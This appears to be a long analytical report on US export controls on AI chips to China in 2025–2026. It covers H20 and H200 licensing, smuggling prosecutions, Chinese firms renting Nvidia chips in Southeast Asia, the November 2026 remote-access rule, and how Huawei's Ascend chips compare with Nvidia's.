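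Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration reversed itself three months later. In August, Trump said Nvidia would pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By the end of that month, the government had not published a rule to put this into effect.

By then the Chinese government had begun to object. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the H20, which Nvidia said did not exist. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders were offended by US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's remark that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s, roughly 1% of what it had sold in the spring.

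### The January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to China in return for a 25% fee, as JD Supra notes. BIS put this into effect on 15 January. Until then it had reviewed such applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would refuse them unless there was an unusual reason not to. It now reviews them case by case if they meet the conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026):

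- The chip must score less than 21,000 TPP and have less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a score of about 20,900, and the B200 fails on both counts.
- American companies must be able to buy the same chip, and sales to China must not delay their orders or use up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.
- China and Macau together can receive at most half as much of the product as customers in the United States.
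- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States.
- The buyer must not serve military users, and must screen anyone who uses the chips over a network. The application must name remote users from China and seven other countries.

The conditions still apply after the sale. Baker McKenzie notes that a Chinese cloud company may not give models trained on the chips to users the licence doesn't cover, unless BIS agrees.

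TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, but the rule covers only exports from the United States, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to America before sending them to China. The United States charges a 25% import tariff when they enter the country. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government collects its share as an import tariff.

The rule is more lenient toward Chinese companies at home than abroad. BIS reviews an application case by case if a Chinese company wants H200s for a data center in Shanghai, but still presumes denial if the same company wants them for a site in Malaysia.

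### How many H200s reached China

The US government approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could buy up to 100,000 chips, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). If all ten bought the maximum, the total would be one million chips.

Few H200s reached China. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was already saying in January that China was "rejecting" the chip. Deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s under its own licences, but required each company to keep most of its allowance outside mainland China.

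Many of the chips went to Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were there in early November, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips by then, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

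Nvidia's accounts fit the smaller number better. The company reported selling $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its $107.6 billion in data center revenue. At $27,000 a chip, the price Reuters gave in late 2025, that would pay for about 89,000 chips. The stock in Hong Kong would cost about $16 billion at that price, so Nvidia can't have counted most of it as sold that quarter.

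On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, returned as chief executive six days later, but no new shipments had been reported by early December.

Beijing's limits make sense as protection for Chinese chipmakers. Huawei and its smaller rivals need large customers to pay for better chips and to find the faults in their software, and most of those customers would rather buy from Nvidia. In November 2025, Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. Import licences let the government relieve the worst shortages without giving Nvidia the whole market. The limits still leave Chinese AI companies short of chips,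 because Huawei can't yet make enough to replace the Nvidia chips in Hong Kong.

A company with 10,000 H200s could do useful work, such as repeating the Apertus training run in 25 days, but a run as large as Grok 4's would take about five years. If someone could link all 600,000 H200s into one machine, the larger run would take about a month.

### Smuggled chips

Chips also enter China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because its researchers relied heavily on cases in news reports and had to judge how many others had escaped notice. If the median is right, China got more AI chips from smugglers in 2024 than from licensed H200 sales in the quarter to October 2026.

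The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's AI chips reached China illegally in the three months after the April 2025 restrictions. The figure covers only deals that reporters could trace, so it can't be compared directly with the think tank's estimate.

The cases prosecutors have proved are smaller. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, perhaps 6,000 chips. On the same day, Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion worth of servers as part of a scheme, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a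 few weeks in 2025.

Another case involves Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore. US prosecutors are investigating whether it took part in smuggling, and a federal indictment alleges that it helped divert Nvidia technology to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

In May 2025, Huang said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Huang admitted this "regretfully" but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its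 safeguards.

Senators of both parties were skeptical. In the opening statements, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the committee, accused Huang of repeatedly lying to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A Justice Department official has said the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The committee also asked about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence.

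### The bills in Congress

The hearing helped get three chip bills added to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. As of 9 December, they were in the House's final version, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass the defense bill within days.

The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling B200-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location. The Match Act deals with chipmaking equipment, including ASML's.

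The ban on B200-class chips would mainly stop a president from allowing their sale to China, as Trump did with the H200. It would not end any legal trade, because BIS already presumes it will refuse to license those chips. The H200 would still get a case-by-case review, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

A year earlier Nvidia, with the White House's support, had defeated a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. The January rule's condition about delays to American orders is a milder version of the same idea.

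### Do the sales keep China dependent?

Supporters say the sales keep China dependent on American technology. Developers who use Nvidia's chips usually write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and would have to adapt and retest them to move to a Chinese chip. Every sale also gives Nvidia money that might otherwise help Huawei improve. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said the H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang has called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

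Some evidence suggests that restrictions push Chinese developers toward technology that the United States can't take away. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often developers copied open-source language-model projects to work on them. Around major US policy announcements, the weekly average rose by 0.143 copies per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted toward methods that need less computing power.

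This is only indirect support for selling chips. The study measures interest in open models, many of which run on Nvidia's chips, and it can't rule out other reasons for the rise, such as better Chinese models. Jin and colleagues also point out that China made technological self-reliance a priority in its 13th Five-Year Plan. That plan began in 2016, six years before the first US controls on AI chips, so selling China more chips is unlikely to make Beijing drop the goal.

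Opponents say the sales reduce America's lead in computing power. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best chip that Nvidia could sell to China with its best chip overall, the B300. The B300 has 23.6 times the processing score of the H20, which was once the only one China could buy, but only 3.54 times the score of the H200. For the same money, the B300's advantage is 5.16 times over the H20 and 2.57 times over the H200. The 3.54 figure probably overstates the gap for training, because it uses the B300's speed on 4-bit numbers. On the 16-bit numbers common in training, the B300 is only about 2.5 times as fast as the H200.

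The number of chips matters as well as their quality. If China has 15% of the world's AI compute, as MUFG's summary suggests, it has the equivalent of about 2.6 million H100s by Stanford HAI's count. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would increase that total by nearly a quarter. The 89,000 or so that Nvidia apparently sold in the quarter to October would add only 3% or 4%.

The argument that chip sales add to China's computing power is stronger than the argument that they make China dependent on Nvidia. Every chip sold adds capacity, but dependence would develop only if Chinese companies bought enough chips to neglect Chinese alternatives, and Beijing has refused to let them. Even without these sales, Chinese developers have reasons to keep using CUDA, because they already own many Nvidia chips and rent more abroad.

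Refusing to sell may still do less in the long run than its supporters hope. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the chip controls to Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to stop other countries from building their own. But the chip controls could last much longer. Samuel Slater had memorized how a cotton mill worked when he left England in 1789, whereas an engineer who leaves ASML can't reproduce an extreme ultraviolet machine from memory, or the thousands of suppliers who make its parts.

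## Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips abroad

While H200s piled up in Hong Kong, Chinese AI companies were using faster Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Thailand and elsewhere. They usually rented the chips from foreign data centers and used them over the internet. US law generally allowed this until 19 November 2026.

### How to use a chip without importing it

Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants to train a model on 5,000 B200s, which Nvidia may not sell to China. A Malaysian cloud company buys the chips and installs them in a data center in Johor, the state next to Singapore. The Shenzhen company rents the chips, uploads its training text and code, and runs the training there. The distance hardly slows the training, because the chips exchange results with each other inside the data center, while the engineers in Shenzhen mostly send commands and check progress. When the training ends, the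 engineers download the model's parameters.

A company can send training text abroad and download the finished model over an ordinary business internet connection. At 10 gigabits a second, the 63 terabytes of text used to train Apertus would take about 14 hours to upload. A finished model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 13 minutes to download. Video takes up far more space, so some companies have carried their data by plane. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

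This was legal because export controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", as the investor Stephen Wu puts it in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that its export rules did not cover computing capacity supplied over a network. BIS confirmed this in 2014, when few people expected anyone to train a valuable model on such capacity.

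### How much they rented

ByteDance seems to be the largest customer. A Wall Street Journal investigation, which Parekh (2026) summarizes in *AI*, found that ByteDance is the main tenant for about $2.5 billion of Aolani Cloud's hardware in Malaysia. ByteDance also reportedly accounts for nearly 70% of the business of DayOne, another data center company. The Journal had reported in March that the Aolani project would use about 36,000 B200s. By total processing performance (TPP), that is equivalent to 82,000 H100s, enough to repeat the Apertus training run in three days or complete one as large as Grok 4's in about seven and a half months.

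The New York Times found that Alibaba used a go-between, Speedmatrix, to run Nvidia chips for it at a data center in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Alibaba also planned to use Nvidia servers at a site in Senawang, south of Kuala Lumpur.

Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, went to Thailand. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in the summer of 2026 that it had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips there. By November it was reportedly looking for more in Europe, according to Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. ("Neoclouds" are specialist companies that rent out AI chips.)

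Nobody has published a reliable total for the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Culper Research estimates that China accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's revenue in its last fiscal year, or more than $43 billion, counting customers outside the country. Culper is a short seller, so it makes money if Nvidia's shares fall.

Trade figures give a rough ceiling on how much computing power Chinese companies could rent in Southeast Asia. A former Biden administration official quoted by Parekh says that Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand are importing about $80 billion of AI chips in 2026. The Aolani project costs about $69,000 per chip, including the surrounding hardware. At that price, $80 billion would buy about 1.15 million B200s, which have the computing power of 2.6 million H100s, about the same as the estimate for all the AI compute inside China.

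Chinese companies could have used only part of that, because American cloud companies also have data centers in the region and some chips move on to other countries. If Chinese customers got a third, they had the equivalent of about 870,000 H100s from one year's imports. The third is a guess, but it is close to Nvidia's own limits. Nvidia asked its cloud partners outside China to keep Chinese customers below a share that varied between 30% and 49%. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) describes the same policy as a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers.

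### Three years of unclear law

The United States first tried to stop Chinese companies from getting around its controls by buying chips through subsidiaries abroad. From 17 November 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. A ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore could no longer buy H100s without the seller needing a licence, but it could still rent them from a Singaporean company.

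In January 2025, BIS moved the part of its 2023 requirement that covered the most powerful chips into the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce that rule, so exporters could not tell whether the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS also warned at the time that sellers might need a licence if they knew that a foreign data center would train models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction, but the warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

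A year later the US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, classed the May 2025 announcement as a rule. That meant the announcement could not formally take effect until BIS had sent it to Congress (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). The office can't make BIS enforce anything, so the practical effect was small.

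BIS answered the exporters on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. But "until further notice", "bona fide operators of data centers" did not have to stop using chips they already had. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not define "bona fide operator".

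The guidance did not stop anyone from renting. That became a bigger issue in the summer, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. By August, BIS was studying how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would address these rentals more directly. It would let BIS treat access to a controlled chip over a network much like an export of the chip, so BIS could require a licence for the rental itself. The bill had still not become law in early December.

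### The rule of 19 November 2026

Without waiting for the bill, the administration released a 132-page rule in mid-November, days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia. It put the rule into force on 19 November without asking for comments first. BIS credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule in its press release (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

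The new rule controls the supply of chips to data centers that rent to Chinese companies, but it still does not control renting directly. Anyone who exports, re-exports or passes on an advanced AI chip now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide, so it also affects Moonshot's search in Europe.

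"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is 95 standard servers with eight H100s each. For the faster B200, the limit is about 333 chips, fewer than five of Nvidia's large racks hold. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center, though only computing power provided to Chinese companies counts toward it.

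A Chinese company that stays below the limit can still do research, train small models and run a modest service for users, but it cannot train frontier models. With 760 H100s, it could repeat the Apertus training run in about 11 months, and a year's rent would be about $20 million at the late-November price. A run as large as Grok 4's would take 67 years.

Four details make the threshold harder to avoid, as Morrison Foerster explains:

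- **Linked data centers count together.** Data centers are linked if they share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a single system, even when the only connection is digital. A cloud company that rents Chinese customers 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Bangkok is over the limit if it runs the two sites this way, and under it if they are separate.
- **Customers seem to count together too.** Two Chinese start-ups with 400 H100s each in the same building would exceed the limit, even if they had nothing to do with each other.
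- **A later change of use counts.** An operator that bought its chips for Malaysian hospitals needs a licence before it switches enough of them to a Chinese customer.
- **Sellers can't simply avoid asking.** In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to find out. The rule calls for "robust due diligence" on customers and their owners, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

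Data centers that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". The US government can't easily switch off chips that a Malaysian company already owns, but it can deny the company more chips.

The rule also requires sellers to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. The requirement doesn't apply if the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Johnson reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips would be diverted from these countries. Brazil, the only one of the five outside Southeast Asia, may be included partly because TikTok has been planning a very large data center in the state of Ceará.

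These examples show what changed:

| Transaction | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells B200s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | Licence | Licence |
| A Malaysian cloud company buys 5,000 B200s to rent to a Chinese company | No licence | Licence |
| A German cloud company does the same | No licence | Licence |
| A German cloud company buys 300 H100s for its only Chinese customer | No licence | No licence |
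| A Malaysian bank buys 100 H100s for its own use | No licence | Licence |
| An American cloud company buys 5,000 B200s for its own site in Malaysia and has no Chinese customers there | No licence | No licence, but the seller must report it |

The bank's position is new. Malaysian companies could buy Nvidia's best chips freely for years, then lost that right within a few days because of what other companies in Malaysia were doing. Four months earlier, the UAE had gained greater access to the chips.

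### The first weeks

A week before the rule took effect, Reuters reported that a large Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to lock in capacity abroad, and that others had already contacted data centers about reserving it. The report relied on three unnamed people and ran in The Business Times as *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

Suppliers reacted quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for such projects.

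Other operators looked for new customers. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quotes the chief executive of Liquid Compute, a price publisher, as saying that Asian data centers with spare capacity are "trying to broker it into the US". On Liquid Compute's index, the rental price of a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. That is a small drop for a market that may be losing some of its largest customers, but most of those customers still had nearly three months before the deadline.

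The effect on Chinese models could be larger. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expects a gap of 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, The Business Times reports. Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the compute for its training and prefers foreign providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). Its next model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. If the largest training runs keep growing at their recent rate, competitors' runs could more than double in size during the extra six months.

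This is a company's private worst-case forecast, passed on by unnamed sources. It may not come true, since Moonshot could get a licence, spread some of its work across many small sites, or find more chips in China.

A delay at another Chinese developer, Z.AI, shows how hard it will be to isolate the rule's effect. Z.AI had planned to release the roughly 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5 in November. It was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but a person familiar with the matter said the new rule could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

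### Can the United States enforce it?

The rule depends on operators knowing who their customers are, but a Chinese company can rent through a firm in Singapore whose ownership is hard to trace. BIS has few people to check. The Center for a New American Security reported in 2025 that BIS had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises the same doubt about enforcement and concerns about the cost of compliance for honest companies.

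However, large training runs are easier to police than this suggests. A company that wanted 10,000 H100s without a licence would have to spread them over at least 14 data centers. That could work for inference, but sites that shared a single training run would probably count as linked. The rule also gives Nvidia and its server makers strong reasons to check their buyers, and there are far fewer of these suppliers than there are data centers.

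Host governments can also help enforce US controls. Malaysia has said that it won't let anyone use the country to get around them. In November it advised its data centers not to serve seven US-blacklisted companies, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). This advice is much narrower than the American rule, since ByteDance and Moonshot can rent chips without being on any such list.

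Surprisingly, Chinese companies are still allowed to build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. Export controls leave this gap because a chip shipped within the United States is not an export. American officials could inspect such a site more easily than one in Johor, but a Chinese company could train a model there just as well.

### Who loses business

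Southeast Asia has the most to lose. According to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. Some of those projects depend on Chinese demand. Garcia Herrero expects lenders to be among the losers.

Supporters of the rule can reply that AI chips are scarce, so other customers will want them. That argument holds for installed chips, which an American start-up can rent immediately, but it is weaker for a half-finished data centre in Johor that was meant for a Chinese tenant. The owner now needs a US licence to fill it with chips, while an American cloud company building nearby does not. Whatever its purpose, the rule gives American companies an advantage over local ones in five countries.

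Companies that rented to Chinese customers in the past also have to worry about the rule's statements on whether some of those deployments were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "contestable". The companies can point to the opinions of 2009 and 2014, and to the 18 months in which the government did not produce its promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule. Parekh argues that a loophole two administrations left open "is a policy choice, not a crime".

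The government could argue that the 2023 requirement applies to some rentals, because it covers chips that are "for" a company headquartered in China. If a cloud company bought thousands of chips for a single Chinese tenant, and the tenant chose the hardware and ran it, a prosecutor could say the chips were for the tenant all along. A cloud company that rented to hundreds of customers, some of them Chinese, would be much safer. The courts may have to decide which rentals the requirement covers.

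### A push toward Chinese chips

The argument that chip sales keep China dependent on Nvidia also applies to renting. Foreign data centers let Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's CUDA software while Beijing limited imports of the H200 chip. Without those data centers, a company like Moonshot would have more reason to adapt its programs to Huawei's chips, and Huawei would gain a demanding customer.

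Beijing's push for Chinese chips weakens this objection, as it does for direct sales. But this argument is more convincing for large internet companies, which have the money and staff to use both Chinese and Nvidia chips, than for a start-up that rents whatever works best.

Renting gave Washington one advantage over selling. Once an H200 is in Shanghai, the United States can't take it back, but a Chinese company that rents in Johor can lose access when its contract ends or the operator gives in to American pressure. With the February deadline, Washington is using that power on a large scale for the first time. This can work only once on the same customers, who will be slower to rely on a foreign data center again, and it can't recover the models they have already trained and downloaded.

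## Huawei: making substitutes under export controls

A Chinese company that loses its rented Nvidia chips in February can turn to one large domestic supplier, Huawei. Huawei designs the Ascend series of AI chips, and SMIC, China's biggest foundry, makes most of the newer ones. Each Ascend is much weaker than Nvidia's current chips, so Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more of them.

China is better placed to do this than almost any other country would be without Nvidia's chips, because it has its own foundries and memory makers, plenty of electricity and a huge home market.

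### Fewer good chips from each wafer

The Dutch government doesn't allow ASML to export its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, so SMIC uses older machines whose light has a wavelength about 14 times longer. To print details too fine for that light, SMIC splits a pattern into several sparser ones and prints them one after another on the same layer. Every extra pass takes machine time, and a slight misalignment can ruin the chip.

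Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimeter. The TSMC process for Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, fits 224 million, so SMIC gets about half as many transistors from the same area, even before discarding defective chips.

Defects are a bigger problem for large chips, since one flaw can spoil the whole piece. Suppose that 70% of Huawei's phone chips work, each with an area of 137 square millimeters. If defects are equally common on a piece of 800 square millimeters, close to the largest size a foundry can print, the share that works is:

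0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 12%

SMIC has to spread the cost of each wafer over the few pieces that work, which is probably why Huawei made its latest chip smaller. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, has two pieces of about 665 square millimeters each, and the new Ascend 950 has two of about 400. At the same defect rate, the smaller size would nearly double the share of good pieces, from 18% to 35%. The 70% figure is only Epoch AI's illustration, as SMIC doesn't publish its real figures.

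Huawei also sells chips that only partly work. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes many versions of the 950 with different numbers of working processor cores and different amounts of memory. Nvidia sorts its processors by quality too, but Huawei also has to sort the memory, and it pairs the weaker memory with the weaker processors.

### The shortage of fast memory

China's memory makers are further behind than its foundries. The leading one, CXMT, began making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in quantity only recently. Before US controls on HBM took effect around the end of 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign-made stacks. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

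Huawei designed the Ascend 950 around this shortage. It sells one version, the 950PR, whose memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, and another, the 950DT, whose memory delivers 4. Epoch AI thinks the PR uses a cheaper kind of memory that CXMT can already make in large amounts. The PR is meant for processing a user's prompt and the DT for generating the answer, so Huawei can save its scarce HBM for the stage that most needs fast memory.

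CXMT was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects that to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese factories, and would still have 11 times as much in 2028. By then the weakness of Huawei's processors would matter nearly as much as the memory shortage.

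### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. The market researcher IDC independently counted 812,000 shipped in China that year.

| Year and measure | Huawei | Nvidia | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, chips worldwide | 800,000 | 4.5 million | Epoch AI |
| 2025, chips shipped in China | 812,000 | 2.2 million | IDC |
| 2026, chips worldwide | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | Epoch AI |
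| 2026, output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | Epoch AI |

The last row converts each chip into H100s by its rated speed. By that measure, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or about 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026.

Many of those 1.5 million chips depend on foreign parts. Epoch AI's estimate includes 430,000 of the older 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled memory, and 80,000 950DTs with smuggled memory. Another 240,000 are 950DTs with Chinese HBM, and the remaining 750,000 are 950PRs. Many of the 910Cs made so far also contain processors from TSMC.

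Epoch AI calculates that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. That estimate understates what China can make for itself, because it leaves out the 950PR, which apparently needs no HBM. Together, the 950PRs and the 950DTs with Chinese memory come to about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2% of Nvidia's output.

### One chip and one cabinet

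The 950DT performs about a quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, half as many as the four-year-old H100 and about a fifth as many as the B300. Its memory speed compares much better, at 4 terabytes a second against the H100's 3.35 and the B300's 8.

Huawei sells the 950DT in cabinets of 64. The table compares Huawei's published specifications with those of a rack of 72 Nvidia B200s. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* gives a power figure of 1.2 megawatts for a group of eight racks, and the table uses an eighth of that for one rack.

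| | Huawei Atlas 950 cabinet | Nvidia GB200 rack |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 64 Ascend 950DTs | 72 B200s |
| 16-bit operations a second | 31 quadrillion | 162 quadrillion |
| Memory | 6.1 TB | 13 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 256 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Power | About 100 kW | About 150 kW |

For each kilowatt, Nvidia's rack does 3.5 times as much arithmetic but moves only 1.5 times as much data from memory.

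Huawei's main response to this gap is to build larger systems. It has announced one with 8,192 chips, but the largest on its product page has 1,024. TechRadar's *The battle of the SuperPODs* compares the announced system with a cluster of 576 Nvidia Rubin chips. Huawei's system would perform 16 quintillion 4-bit operations a second, compared with 28.8 quintillion for Nvidia's. At about 100 kilowatts a cabinet, Huawei's would draw nearly 13 megawatts, while Nvidia's would draw about 2.

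### Replacing 10,000 Nvidia chips

The number of Ascends needed to replace an Nvidia chip depends on the task. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates how many Ascend 950DTs match one B300 for different kinds of work. The table applies those ratios to 10,000 B300s, which would cost about $400 million. They would draw about 21 megawatts if each used as much power as a B200 does in Nvidia's rack.

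| What the Ascends have to match | 950DTs per B300 | 950DTs needed | Power | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory size and speed | 2 | 20,000 | 31 MW | $0.4 billion |
| Output when running models | 2.9–3.3 | 29,000–33,000 | 45–52 MW | $0.6–0.7 billion |
| Rated arithmetic speed | 5 | 50,000 | 78 MW | $1 billion |
| Training a frontier model | 8–10 | 80,000–100,000 | 125–156 MW | $1.6–2 billion |

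The costs assume a price of $20,000 for a 950DT, which is Epoch AI's guess, and the power figures assume full cabinets drawing Huawei's stated maximum. Cunningham is more optimistic and thinks a 950DT uses about as much energy per token as a B300. That would require each 950DT to draw about 0.7 kilowatts, less than half its share of the cabinet's 100 kilowatts. Actual power use is usually below the maximum, but this is also true of Nvidia's racks.

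Training has the worst ratio partly because of the links between chips. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei's largest system would link 64 chips in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a group and then eight groups, so data for a distant chip would have to cross shared links that may be congested. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many parts for each token, suit this design better than some others because they send many tiny messages and so depend less on the capacity of each link.

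Huawei's software, CANN, also wastes more of the hardware's speed than Nvidia's CUDA does. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". Programmers can fix these faults, and they have a strong reason to when they can't get Nvidia chips. But a cluster of 100,000 chips will always have more parts that can fail than one of 10,000, and a single failure can stall the whole training run.

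Electricity is a smaller obstacle. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of China's power supply that could help it narrow the gap. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that Chinese data centers of all kinds can use 24 gigawatts. Even the 100,000 Ascends in the last row would need less than 1% of that power, but they would take almost a third of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

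Huawei's chips are not a workable substitute for Nvidia's at a national scale. Matching the combined rated speed of all the chips Nvidia makes in 2026 would take about 46 million Huawei 950DTs and 72 gigawatts of power, three times the capacity of China's data centers. At its 2026 rate of production, Huawei would need about 30 years to make that many chips.

### Counting chips from space

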